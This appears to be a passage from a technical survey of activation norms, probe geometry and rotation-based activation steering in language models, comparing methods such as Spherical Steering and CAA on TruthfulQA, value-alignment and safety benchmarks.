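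$$w \cdot x > b\,\|x\|$$

Normalizing therefore replaces a fixed threshold with one that grows in proportion to the norm.

Suppose that $w$ has length one and activations have an average norm of 100. A raw threshold of 20 then matches a unit-norm threshold of 0.2 for an activation of average length, but not for shorter or longer ones:

| Norm | Cosine with $w$ | Raw score | Raw probe | Unit-norm probe |
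|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.24 | 19.2 | no | yes |
| 150 | 0.15 | 22.5 | yes | no |

The two probes rarely disagree when norms are similar. If the norms have a coefficient of variation of 8 percent, the probes almost never disagree unless the cosine is between 0.17 and 0.24. In Gemma-2-9B, where the measured coefficient is 53 percent, norms just one standard deviation from the average widen this range to 0.13–0.43.

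A probe's threshold is seldom zero in practice, because activations share a large mean $\mu$. A probe with weight vector $w$ that separates activations around this mean has threshold $w \cdot \mu$, which is zero only if $w$ is perpendicular to $\mu$.

Normalizing also changes how much each example influences training. In logistic regression, the usual training method, each example changes $w$ by an amount proportional to the prediction error times the activation, so long activations have more influence, as they do in a standard SAE. Normalizing removes this effect of length. It also strengthens a penalty on large weights. To get the same scores from vectors 100 times shorter, $w$ must be 100 times longer, which makes a penalty on its squared length 10,000 times larger.

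### Accuracy on seven models

Aparin and Gaintseva trained three kinds of linear probe, using raw activations, unit-norm activations and the norm alone. The concepts were truthfulness (TruthfulQA), toxicity (CivilComments) and sentiment (SST-2 and IMDB, two sets of film reviews). These are the accuracies in percent, averaged over seven models and for Gemma-2-9B alone:

| Dataset | Raw, average | Unit-norm, average | Norm only, average | Raw, Gemma | Unit-norm, Gemma | Norm only, Gemma |
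|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 73.6 | 73.7 | 54.0 | 57.6 | 58.4 | 51.7 |
| SST-2 | 88.1 | 88.1 | 50.3 | 71.6 | 71.0 | 48.8 |
| CivilComments | 79.0 | 78.9 | 51.3 | 65.9 | 65.0 | 46.6 |
| IMDB | 84.9 | 84.8 | 52.2 | 75.4 | 74.5 | 51.1 |

Across the 28 combinations of model and dataset, the scores of the raw and unit-norm probes never differed by more than 0.9 points. The unit-norm probe was better in 10 cases and worse in 13. The norm-only probes scored between 45.2 and 57.9 percent, close to chance. On TruthfulQA they scored above 50 percent in all seven models, so the norm may contain a little information about truthfulness, or about something correlated with it in that dataset.

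Gemma provides the strongest test because the norms of its last prompt tokens vary widely, and normalizing still lowered the probe's score by at most 0.9 points. In the Llama and Qwen models, these norms are so similar that the raw and unit-norm probes could hardly have given different results.

However, Gemma's probes were weak overall, possibly because of how they were trained. In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) found that probes trained on raw activations from the same model family and size scored 50 percent on 25 of 27 concepts, which they attribute to the lack of centring. Poorly trained probes might also miss a contribution from the norm.

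A raw probe can make some use of the norm. Longer activations tend to have a larger component along the shared mean, and a linear probe can read that component. Since the raw probes did no better than the unit-norm ones, the norm adds little that a linear probe can use for these concepts. (A concept that made activations either unusually short or unusually long would escape a norm-only linear probe, which has a single cutoff.)

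Probes for these concepts can therefore discard the norm. But ordinary Euclidean probes, which keep it, did almost equally well, so the experiment gives no practical reason to switch to angular ones. It also casts doubt on the idea that the SAEs whose scores used less of the norm were less accurate on sentiment because the norm carries much information about it. If it did, unit-norm probes should have done clearly worse on film reviews.

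### Information that the norm does carry

In the Llama and Qwen models, a cutoff on the norm would usually identify the first token, although a unit-norm probe could also find it from its massive activations. Later positions are harder to tell apart by norm. Aparin and Gaintseva found that in most instruction-tuned models, the average norm of generated tokens at a given layer is nearly constant across positions.

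The evidence on word frequency is indirect. Acharya and colleagues cite earlier work linking a few high-variance coordinates to token frequency. Large coordinates lengthen an activation, so frequent and rare words may differ in norm, but they also affect its direction.

Recent work on confidence looks at parts of an activation instead of its total norm. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) splits the last token's activation into a part that has a large direct effect on the logits through the unembedding matrix and a remainder that has little direct effect. Confidence neurons write to this remainder. The remainder predicted whether the model's answer was correct, but adding it to a predictor that already used the other part barely improved the predictions. *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models* (2026) predicts correctness from features that include the norm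 of every attention and feed-forward output. These norms measure how much each sublayer added to the activation, which the norm of the final sum doesn't show.

The magnitude of an activation along a concept's direction can be confused with the activation's norm. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the linear representation hypothesis as the idea that concepts correspond to directions and that a concept's intensity is the magnitude along its direction. This magnitude is a single component of the activation, and it affects the cosine between the activation and the concept's direction. Suppose an activation has norm 100 and a component of 30 along that direction. If that component rises to 45 and the rest of the activation stays the same, the cosine rises from 0.30 to 0.43, while the norm grows by less than 6 percent.

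### A magnitude code in small recurrent networks

Networks can learn to store information in magnitudes. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) studied gated recurrent units (GRUs), an older type of network that reads one token at a time and keeps what it has read in one state vector. The GRUs had to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order.

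The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 numbers in their state, gave each symbol the same direction at every position and marked the position by scale. Suppose the scales are 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and $e_a$ is the vector for the symbol $a$. The sequence $a, b, c$ then becomes

$$e_a + 0.1\,e_b + 0.01\,e_c$$

The output layer picks $a$, the largest term. The network then receives $a$ as its next input and removes it from the state, which leaves $b$ as the largest term. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network removes the terms one at a time, like the layers of an onion.

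To test this account, they tried to replace one symbol in the state by subtracting its vector and adding another symbol's at the scale for that position. In networks of size 64, the output changed as intended 87 percent of the time. Methods for finding a separate set of directions for each position, or for each pair of neighbouring symbols, succeeded at most 1 percent of the time. Linear probes trained to read the whole sequence at once also failed.

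In networks of size 512 and above, separate directions for each position worked at least 91 percent of the time. The number of available dimensions probably explains the difference, because storing 30 symbols in about ten positions by direction alone takes about 300 directions, while the magnitude code takes only 30.

Dividing the state by its norm would preserve most of this code, because it leaves the ratios between the terms unchanged. It would merge only states that point the same way, such as $1.1\,e_a$ for $a, a$ and $1.11\,e_a$ for $a, a, a$ in the simplified version above. The onion code is therefore better evidence against the linear representation hypothesis than against treating whole activations as directions. Csordás and colleagues suspect that similar codes could arise in transformers but did not test any.

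### Which angle is meant

Training does not determine the angles between concepts. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, start from the last step of a language model, which gives the next word $y$ a probability proportional to $\exp(h \cdot \gamma_y)$. Here $h$ is the final normalized activation and $\gamma_y$ is the word's vector in the unembedding matrix. For any invertible matrix $A$,

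$$(A^{-\top}h)\cdot(A\gamma_y) = h\cdot\gamma_y$$

so one can transform both sets of vectors without changing any prediction. If two concepts have the unembedding directions $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, they are at 90 degrees. Doubling the first coordinate of every unembedding vector and halving that of $h$ turns the directions into $(2, 1)$ and $(2, -1)$, which are at 53 degrees.

Whether the ordinary angle means anything depends on which of these transformations we allow. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations are treated as equivalent. The angle between two concepts has a fixed value if we allow only rotations, but not if we allow any invertible $A$, as above. RMSNorm is a reason to allow only rotations inside the residual stream, because it divides by the Euclidean norm,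 which rotations preserve and stretching does not. Even then, concepts at 90 degrees are not necessarily independent.

Park and colleagues instead choose an inner product that builds this independence in. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other, as language and gender do in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". A causal inner product is one in which the directions of all such pairs are perpendicular. To find it, they assume that the values of separable concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn evenly from the vocabulary. In the form that Acharya and colleagues use, it is

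$$\langle u, v\rangle_C = u^\top \Sigma^{-1} v$$

where $\Sigma$ describes how the unembedding vectors vary. This is whitening again, with statistics from the vocabulary instead of from activations. In the example, if $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix at first, it has 4 and 1 on its diagonal after the stretch, and the causal inner product of the two concepts is zero both times.

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) points out that this requirement cannot hold for every concept at once, because three independent concepts cannot all be perpendicular in two dimensions. Finding perpendicular concepts is also weak evidence that the inner product is right. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this line of work, reports that concepts are perpendicular practically everywhere, even where they should not be.

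Acharya and colleagues tested whether the causal inner product helps transfer concepts between languages within a model, using 17 models and four language pairs. For each pair, they fitted a rotation from one language's representations to the other's, with and without first whitening by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, and compared the transferred concept direction with the true one. Whitening gave a better match in 50.3 percent of the 68 cases, and whitening with a fake $\Sigma$ that had the same variances along random axes did so in 51.0 percent. The axes of the real $\Sigma$ therefore gave no measurable benefit.

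This result may not count against the causal inner product itself. The study computed its concept directions from differences between activations, and appears to have multiplied them by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) applies $A$ to unembedding vectors and $A^{-\top}$ to activations. If $A$ is $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, the correct factor for activations is $\Sigma^{1/2}$.

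Another finding from the same study fits the theory better. Concept directions measured in activations lay disproportionately along axes where the unembedding vectors vary little, while directions taken from the unembedding matrix lay more along the high-variance axes. According to Park and colleagues, the direction that changes a concept in activations is $\Sigma^{-1}$ times its unembedding direction, which shrinks the high-variance part. In the example, $(2, 1)$ becomes $(0.5, 1)$, and the high-variance axis's share of the squared length falls from 80 to 20 percent.

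### The best directions for probing and for steering

If the causal inner product is not the ordinary one, the direction that detects a concept and the direction that changes it should differ in ordinary coordinates. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) measured this difference for truthfulness and sentiment in instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B.

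They compared a range of directions computed from the same examples:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the mean activations with and without the concept, and $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within each group. A large $\lambda$ gives $\Delta\mu$, the usual steering direction. A small $\lambda$ turns the direction away from axes along which activations vary for other reasons.

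For example, let $\Delta\mu = (1, 1)$, with a variance of 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second. At $\lambda = 0$ the direction is $(0.11, 1)$, which gives little weight to the noisy first axis. It separates the two groups by 1.05 standard deviations, compared with 0.63 for $\Delta\mu$. But adding it to an activation barely moves the first coordinate, even though the groups differ equally in both.

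Sadeghi and Becker scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random one without it. To steer, they added $a\|h\|w$ to each activation $h$, where $w$ is the steering direction and $a$ sets the strength, so the change in the activation's direction did not depend on its norm. Stronger steering affects more than the concept, so they compared all directions at strengths that produced the same side effect, a small fixed change in the model's predictions on 200 neutral sentences. They measured the steering effect as the change in the model's preference for true answers over false ones, or for positive words over negative ones.

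Probing worked best near $\lambda = \tau$, where $\tau$ is the average variance per coordinate. AUROC peaked at 0.96 to 0.98 and fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at $\Delta\mu$. Steering was strongest with $\lambda$ between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$, closer to $\Delta\mu$, in all six combinations of model and concept. This table gives steering effects as percentages of the effect of $\Delta\mu$. The last two columns come from a control in which the probe and the steering used matching texts.

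| Concept | Model | Effect at $\tau$ | Best intermediate direction | Effect at $\tau$, matched | Best intermediate, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 21 | 101 | 29 | 104 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 25 | 110 | 19 | 108 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 64 | 107 | 130 | 187 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 76 | 131 | 22 | 103 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 79 | 156 | 34 | 131 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 100 | 127 | 54 | 99 |

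The best probe was usually a poor steering direction for truthfulness. For sentiment, it seemed almost as good as $\Delta\mu$, but most of that advantage disappeared with matched texts. Gemma's truthfulness figures in the control are high mainly because the effect of $\Delta\mu$ fell by two thirds without the instruction in the prompt.

The best steering direction was also closer to $\Delta\mu$ than the best probe was in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was an early layer of Llama, where $\Delta\mu$ did not steer toward truthfulness at all. When Sadeghi and Becker rotated activations instead of adding to them, only four of the six combinations reached the required side effect, and the same order held in all four.

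Most of the pattern is explained by a simple model in which only the part of a push along $\Delta\mu$ changes behaviour, so the effect depends on the cosine between the chosen direction and $\Delta\mu$. The model's predicted steering curves had correlations of 0.91 to 1.00 with the measured ones. Near the best probe, the cosine was only 0.25 to 0.46 (63 to 76 degrees), and with the side effect held fixed, the push could be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong. A concept score based on the best probe can therefore differ greatly from one based on $\Delta\mu$, even though both directions represent the same concept.

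The gap was smaller for a third concept, whether the model lacks a correct answer to a factual question. Steering along the probe direction made Qwen and Gemma answer "I don't know" about as often as steering along $\Delta\mu$ did, and $\Delta\mu$ worked better only in Llama.

Sadeghi and Becker also transferred directions between models, using linear maps fitted to neutral text. For truthfulness and sentiment, transferred probes kept 81 to 91 percent of the target model's AUROC above chance, while transferred mean differences kept 44 to 93 percent of the target model's steering effect. The probe kept the larger share in 11 of 12 cases. The cases cover only three models, and the maps fitted text about the concepts less well than neutral text, so part of the loss in steering may come from the maps.

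## Steering by rotation

Rotation steering turns an activation toward a concept without changing the activation's norm. *Spherical Steering* (You, Deng and Chen, 2026) introduced a version that beat additive methods by a wide margin on TruthfulQA. But this version also sets the steering strength separately for each token, and other experiments suggest that doing so matters more than keeping the norm.

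### What addition does to the norm

Additive steering replaces an activation $h$ with $h + \lambda\mu$, where $\mu$ is the concept's unit vector and $\lambda$ is the same for every token. The norm changes by the factor

$$\frac{\|h+\lambda\mu\|}{\|h\|} = \sqrt{1 + \frac{2\lambda\,\mu\cdot h + \lambda^2}{\|h\|^2}}$$

The change depends on the activation's norm and on its angle to $\mu$, so one vector has different effects on different tokens. With $\lambda = 39.5$:

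| Norm before | Angle to $\mu$ before | Angle after | Norm after | Change in norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80° | 46° | 68.9 | +38% |
| 100 | 80° | 60° | 113.7 | +14% |
| 200 | 80° | 69° | 210.5 | +5% |
| 100 | 100° | 77° | 100.9 | +1% |

You et al. object that these uncontrolled changes in norm disturb the model. The changes are small when steering is mild. Most activations are nearly perpendicular to any given direction, and adding a perpendicular vector a tenth as long as the activation lengthens it by only 0.5 percent. A vector half the activation's length lengthens it by 12 percent, and one of equal length by 41 percent.

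They also compared the activation norms of correct and incorrect answers to TruthfulQA in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The averages differed by less than 1 percent at every layer. This fits the poor results of norm-only probes and means that steering toward truthfulness does not require changing the norm, though it does not show that changing the norm does harm.

### How Spherical Steering works

The method starts with the same direction as contrastive activation addition (CAA), a common additive method. This direction is the difference between two mean activations, scaled to a unit vector $\mu$. Here the means come from the last tokens of correct and wrong answers to the same questions, and $\mu$ points toward the correct answers.

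While the model generates text, the method measures the angle $\theta$ between each new token's activation and $\mu$. It then moves the activation's direction $u = h/\|h\|$ a fraction $t$ of the way toward $\mu$, along the great circle that connects them, which is the shortest path on the sphere:

$$u' = \frac{\sin((1-t)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,u + \frac{\sin(t\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,\mu$$

Multiplying $u'$ by $\|h\|$ restores the original norm. The conference page for *Spherical Steering* compares this to turning a compass needle without changing its length.

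A gate sets the fraction $t$ for each token. It compares how well the activation matches $\mu$ and the opposite direction, $-\mu$, which stands for false answers. The scores are $e^{\kappa\cos\theta}$ and $e^{-\kappa\cos\theta}$, the exponential part of the von Mises–Fisher density. Dividing each score by their sum gives two probabilities, and the probability of $-\mu$ minus that of $\mu$ is

$$\delta = -\tanh(\kappa\cos\theta)$$

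The gate leaves the activation alone if $\delta$ is at most a threshold $\beta$. Otherwise it sets

$$t = \alpha\,\frac{\delta-\beta}{1-\beta}$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the maximum fraction. You and colleagues choose $\kappa$ as a setting instead of fitting it to activations, so it does not matter here that a single von Mises–Fisher distribution describes real activations poorly.

They suggest $\kappa = 20$, which makes the gate almost a switch. With $\beta = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 0.8$, it does this:

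| Angle to $\mu$ before | Fraction $t$ | Turn | Angle after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | 0° | 90° |
| 92° | 0.35 | 32° | 60° |
| 95° | 0.73 | 70° | 25° |
| 100° | 0.80 | 80° | 20° |

The gate opens at about 91 degrees and is nearly fully open by 95. Between about 91 and 100 degrees, activations that start further from $\mu$ end up closer to it. An activation that starts at 90 degrees stays there, while one that starts only slightly further from $\mu$ ends at 60.

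### Rotation compared with addition

Take an activation of norm 100 at 80 degrees to $\mu$, and turn it to 60 degrees. (With $\beta = 0.3$ the gate would leave this activation alone, so the example concerns only the rotation.) The fraction is $t = 20/80$, and the formula gives

$$h' = 0.879\,h + 34.7\,\mu = 0.879\,(h + 39.5\,\mu)$$

The rotated activation has norm 100. Adding $39.5\,\mu$ without the factor of 0.879 gives the same direction with norm 113.7. More generally, a rotation is an addition followed by a rescaling. Aparin and Gaintseva derived the coefficient on $\mu$ for reaching a chosen concept score. An additive method that computed this coefficient for every token would reach all the same directions.

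The next normalization layer removes the difference in norm, so the two versions diverge only after later updates, which turn the longer activation less. A perpendicular update of size 50 turns the activation of norm 100 by 26.6 degrees and the one of norm 113.7 by 23.7 degrees. Addition therefore makes the new direction slightly more persistent, which could help the steering or make it harder for later layers to correct mistakes.

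The difference grows with steering strength, and Spherical Steering uses large angles. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = -0.05$, the settings You and colleagues used for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, an activation at 95 degrees turns by 54 degrees. Adding a vector to reach the same direction would make the activation 51 percent longer.

### Results on TruthfulQA

You et al. compared their method with three others that change activations. CAA and inference-time intervention (ITI) add vectors, and SADI-HEAD rescales the outputs of selected attention heads. They also compared it with putting five example questions and answers in the prompt. The multiple-choice score averages three measures of whether the model gives correct answers a higher probability than wrong ones. The open-ended score is the share of answers that are true multiplied by the share that are informative, both estimated by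 judge models.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | Llama-3.1-8B, open-ended | Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | Qwen2.5-7B, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2 | 48.2 | 39.2 | 74.4 |
| Five examples | 42.1 | 38.9 | 46.3 | 76.9 |
| ITI | 42.0 | 40.3 | 43.1 | 67.8 |
| CAA | 40.5 | 49.7 | 43.2 | 68.0 |
| SADI-HEAD | 41.7 | 51.2 | 41.7 | 69.1 |
| Spherical Steering | 53.2 | 54.6 | 51.6 | 77.8 |

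In multiple choice, rotation beat the better additive method by 11.2 points in Llama and 8.4 in Qwen, both instruction-tuned models. The open-ended gains over the unsteered models were smaller, at 6.4 and 3.4 points.

Those open-ended gains have different causes in the two models. In Llama, the share of informative answers rose from 58.6 to 66.6 percent, while the share of true answers barely changed (82.3 percent before and 82.1 after). The prompt includes an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless certain, which is a true but uninformative answer. The steered model apparently gave this kind of answer less often. In Qwen, the share of true answers rose from 83.7 to 88.0 percent, and the share of informative ones barely changed.

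The additive methods made Qwen even more cautious. With ITI and CAA, at least 99 percent of its answers were true, but only 68 to 69 percent were informative. The additive vectors may have been too strong for open-ended answers. If so, a weaker setting might have scored better.

Rotation also improved Llama's accuracy on five other multiple-choice benchmarks, but the gains varied widely. On StoryCloze, which asks for the better ending to a short story, rotation raised accuracy from 74.7 to 89.1 percent, while CAA reached 79.0 percent. On COPA, a test of cause and effect, rotation raised accuracy from 83 to 95 percent, but that test set has only 100 questions. On the other three, which cover general knowledge, reading comprehension and ambiguous sentences, the gains were 1.5 to 2.8 points.

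Rotation also improved scores when the prompt included example questions. With examples alone, Llama ranked the best correct answer above every wrong one on 38.3 percent of TruthfulQA questions, and adding rotation raised this to 52.4 percent. The open-ended score rose from 38.9 to 42.8, still lower than the unsteered model's score without examples.

### Strength, gating and layers

Keeping the norm does not prevent damage from turning too far. You and colleagues varied the maximum fraction $\alpha$ at layer 24 of the base Llama model. The second column is the percentage of questions on which the best correct answer ranked first:

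| $\alpha$ | Best answer ranked first | True | Informative | Open-ended score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.1 | 37.9 | 95.8 | 36.2 |
| 0.5 | 33.9 | 59.2 | 91.7 | 54.3 |
| 0.6 | 37.1 | 75.4 | 71.6 | 54.0 |
| 0.8 | 44.4 | 93.6 | 25.3 | 23.7 |
| 1.0 | 46.2 | 96.9 | 11.7 | 11.4 |

The norm stayed the same in every row, but at $\alpha = 1$ only 12 percent of the answers were informative. At these settings, the gate moves an activation at 100 degrees to within 0.2 degrees of $\mu$. Every such token then points in almost the same direction, so the next sublayer can no longer distinguish them. Multiple-choice accuracy still kept rising, so it is a poor guide to whether the model can still write useful answers.

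The gate reduces this damage by leaving some tokens unrotated. You et al. compared gated rotation in Qwen with a version that rotated every token by the same fraction of its angle. Multiple-choice accuracy peaked at $\alpha = 0.8$ with the gate and at 0.7 without it. The open-ended score stayed stable up to $\alpha = 1$ with the gate but fell sharply beyond 0.6 without it. The ungated version still beat the additive methods, so the gate cannot explain all of rotation's advantage over them.

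The number of layers steered affected open-ended answers more than the choice between rotation and addition. Rotating at two layers of the instruction-tuned Llama instead of one raised the open-ended score from 52.2 to 73.9, almost entirely by making answers more informative. Three layers gave 74.4, and four gave 70.6. Multiple-choice accuracy changed little up to three layers and then dropped. You et al. suggest that later layers affect how the model writes more than which answer it prefers. Steering at several layers might also help additive methods, so it would be useful to repeat this sweep with addition.

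They also compared ungated rotation with CAA at similar reductions in the activations' effective rank, a measure of how many directions the activations spread over. Rotation had 8 to 10 points higher multiple-choice accuracy. The paper gives $\beta = 0.999$ as the setting that disables the gate, but by its formula this would keep the gate almost always closed, so the intended value is probably $-0.999$. Matching the effective rank does not match the angles by which the two methods turn the activations, so rotation may still have turned them further.

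### What causes the gain

Spherical Steering differs from CAA in at least three ways: it keeps the norm, skips some tokens, and adapts the size of the turn to each remaining token. Even without the gate, turning by a fixed fraction of the angle scales the intervention to the activation's norm and turns badly aligned activations further, while adding a fixed vector does neither.

The gate also complicates comparisons between directions. Sadeghi and Becker, who tested a gated rotation in November 2026, measured how far the gate opened on neutral sentences and on the texts they wanted to steer. On a scale from 0 to 1, these are the averages for the difference of means $\Delta\mu$ and for a direction closer to the best probe, the one they label $10\tau$:

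| Concept | Model | $\Delta\mu$, neutral | $\Delta\mu$, steered texts | $10\tau$, neutral | $10\tau$, steered texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.22 |

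With $\Delta\mu$, the direction that Spherical Steering uses, the gate was always open in Gemma and always closed for sentiment in Llama. This is probably because the gate measures the angle from the origin without first centring the activations. If the mean activation lies clearly on one side of the plane perpendicular to $\Delta\mu$, nearly every activation lies on that side too, whatever the text is about. Subtracting the midpoint between the two groups before measuring the angle should make the gate more selective.

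Sadeghi and Becker set the steering strength of each direction by its side effect on neutral text. With $10\tau$ in Llama and Qwen, the gate opened much further on the steered texts than on neutral ones, so this direction got a larger push for the same measured side effect. For truthfulness, the best intermediate direction appeared to steer 1.73 times as strongly as $\Delta\mu$ in Llama and 1.40 times in Qwen, compared with 1.01 and 1.10 times under addition. They caution that these results mix the effects of the rotation's geometry and the gate. They did not run an ungated rotation, which would separate the two.

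A study of safety steering comes closer to separating them because it gives addition the same gate. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?*, steer models away from seven categories of harmful content. For each prompt, their method estimates the risk in every category, combines the categories' safety directions into a unit vector $v$ perpendicular to the activation, and chooses an angle $\theta$. It then rotates the last prompt token's activation, with norm $\rho$ and direction $u$:

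$$h' = \rho\,(\cos\theta\;u + \sin\theta\;v)$$

They replaced the rotation with three kinds of addition, keeping $v$ and $\theta$ the same. The last three columns give the percentage of harmful prompts that the model handled safely, as judged by GPT-4.1-mini:

| Change to the activation | Actual turn if $\theta = 45°$ | Actual turn if $\theta = 150°$ | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
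| Rotation | 45° | 150° | 93.8 | 92.7 | 97.5 |
| Add $2\rho\sin(\theta/2)\,v$ | 37° | 63° | 92.2 | 90.4 | 97.1 |
| Add $\rho\sin\theta\,v$, then restore the norm | 35° | 27° | 88.0 | 85.9 | 96.6 |
| Add $\rho\sin\theta\,v$ | 35° | 27° | 87.4 | 83.6 | 95.9 |

The last two rows have the same direction and differ only in norm. Restoring the norm improved the result by 0.6 points in Qwen, 2.3 in Llama and 0.8 in Gemma. These are the study's cleanest estimates of the benefit of keeping the norm, and they are much smaller than the full gap between rotation and the last row.

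Wang and colleagues take the rest of the gap as evidence for the spherical update itself, but every additive version turned the activation less than the rotation did. Adding a perpendicular vector can never turn an activation by 90 degrees or more. This limit matters most in Qwen, where the maximum angles were 120 to 150 degrees. The last two versions turned Qwen's activations by only 27 to 41 degrees at maximum risk, and scored barely above the unsteered model's 86.4 percent. The angles were also tuned for rotation and not retuned for addition.

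The angle may not fully explain the results in Llama. The maximum angles there were 22.5 to 45 degrees, so the turns in the second and third rows differed by at most 2.2 degrees. But their results differed by 4.5 points, even though the better version let the norm grow. Either the effect depends very steeply on the angle in this range, or something else contributed.

Adapting the strength to each prompt mattered more than restoring the norm. When Wang and colleagues used the same angle every time the method steered, the result fell by 4.8 points in Qwen, 4.6 in Llama and 1.0 in Gemma. Rotation alone also doesn't guarantee strong steering. Llama handled 77.2 and 78.8 percent of the prompts safely with two versions of ORBIT, an earlier rotation method, compared with 87.1 percent with CAA, although CAA also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

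*Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian et al., 2026) independently compared Spherical Steering and CAA by using each to make models prefer answers that express one of 20 human values, such as achievement or tradition. Both methods used the same difference of means, and the researchers tuned the settings of each. In Llama-3.1-8B, rotation raised the share of matching answers by 17.57 points and addition by 17.64. In Qwen3.5-9B, rotation raised it by 9.4 points and addition by 11.7. The test sets were small, with about 20 questions per value, so the gap in Qwen is roughly nine questions out of 400.

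Abootorabi and colleagues also checked whether the steering directions matched Schwartz's theory, which arranges human values on a circle with compatible ones next to each other. For each value, they averaged the change each method made to activations, then compared the cosines between these averages with the values' positions on the circle. The rank correlation was 0.50 for addition and 0.49 for rotation in Llama, and 0.46 and 0.40 in Qwen. Averaging may put rotation at a disadvantage, because its changes vary more between activations.

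Neither result shows the large advantage that You and colleagues found on TruthfulQA. The values study used only multiple-choice questions, so it does not test whether rotation preserves the quality of longer answers. But the advantage on TruthfulQA was largest in multiple choice, where the values study found none. Aparin and Gaintseva ran a more direct test with six steering methods, turning each activation to the same angle and varying only the norm.

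### Earlier and later methods

Householder pseudo-rotation, which Pham and Nguyen published in 2024, already treated the direction and norm of an activation separately. As You and colleagues describe it, the method learns a plane that separates desirable activations from undesirable ones, and uses reflection to preserve the norm. Reflecting $h$ across a plane with unit normal $w$ gives

$$h' = h - 2\,(w\cdot h)\,w$$

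This operation also adds a multiple of $w$ to the activation, using the only nonzero multiple that leaves the norm unchanged. For example, adding 34.7 times $w$ to an activation of norm 100 changes its angle to $w$ from 100 to 80 degrees. A second trained component predicts how far to turn each activation, while Spherical Steering needs no training beyond computing two averages.

Angular Steering, which Vu and Nguyen introduced in 2025, rotates activations within a fixed two-dimensional plane. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes this plane as the one defined by the steering vector and the main direction of variation among the steering vectors of all layers. The rotation leaves the part of the activation outside the plane unchanged, which limits how well the result can align with the concept. If an activation has norm 100 and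 its part in the plane has length 30, no rotation within the plane can raise its concept score above 0.30. Spherical Steering avoids this limit because its plane always contains the activation.

Nguyen and colleagues ask which rotation does the least damage to other concepts. For an activation $h$ of length one and a concept direction $d$, they fix the concept score at a target $a$ and look for the new activation $x$ that minimizes

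$$(x-h)^\top\Sigma\,(x-h) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x\| = 1,\;\; d\cdot x = a$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ sets the penalty for changing the activation in each direction. If the penalty is the same in all directions, the best choice is the great-circle rotation of Spherical Steering. Otherwise a slightly larger rotation may be better. For example, suppose $h = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, $d = (0, 0, 1)$ and the target score is 0.5. The great-circle rotation gives $(0.52, 0.69, 0.5)$. If the penalty for changing the first coordinate is nine times as large as for the others, the best choice is about $(0.59, 0.64, 0.5)$. The angle of rotation rises from 30 to 30.5 degrees, but the first coordinate changes by about 0.015 instead of 0.08.

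They estimate $\Sigma$ as the average of $hh^\top$ over ordinary text, so the measure of damage gives more weight to changes in directions where activations are usually large. Because the activations aren't centred, their mean contributes to $\Sigma$, and a few tokens with massive activations could dominate it unless they are dropped or normalized. In Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy on six benchmarks fell as this measure rose, with correlations stronger than −0.9. Stronger steering would probably lower accuracy and raise many other measures of damage too, so the correlations are only weak support for this choice of $\Sigma$.

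*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* replaces the single target direction with two sets of examples on the sphere, one of desired activations and one of undesired ones. It starts from a Schrödinger bridge, the smallest change to a random motion that makes it carry one distribution into another. Here the bridge runs from the undesired activations to the desired ones. At each activation, the method averages the directions toward nearby desired examples and subtracts the average direction toward undesired ones. It can therefore move two activations in different directions, whereas Spherical Steering turns both toward $\mu$.

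This method takes its strength from the same von Mises–Fisher scores, but without a threshold:

$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{2\kappa\cos\theta}}$$

With $\kappa = 20$, the strength is 0.97 at 95 degrees, 0.5 at 90 and 0.03 at 85. According to the paper, such a score can be high for a prompt unrelated to the examples. For example, a mathematics question might happen to lie on the "false" side of a truthfulness direction, and steering it could only do harm. In the paper's experiments, several earlier steering methods improved TruthfulQA scores but did substantially worse on general knowledge and mathematics.

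A second gate therefore compares each prompt with the examples and weakens or stops the steering if few examples are nearby. The paper also describes a simpler version of this gate that works with existing steering methods. Adding it to both CAA and Spherical Steering would help show how much of the difference between them comes from rotation.

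## Separating angle from norm in steering

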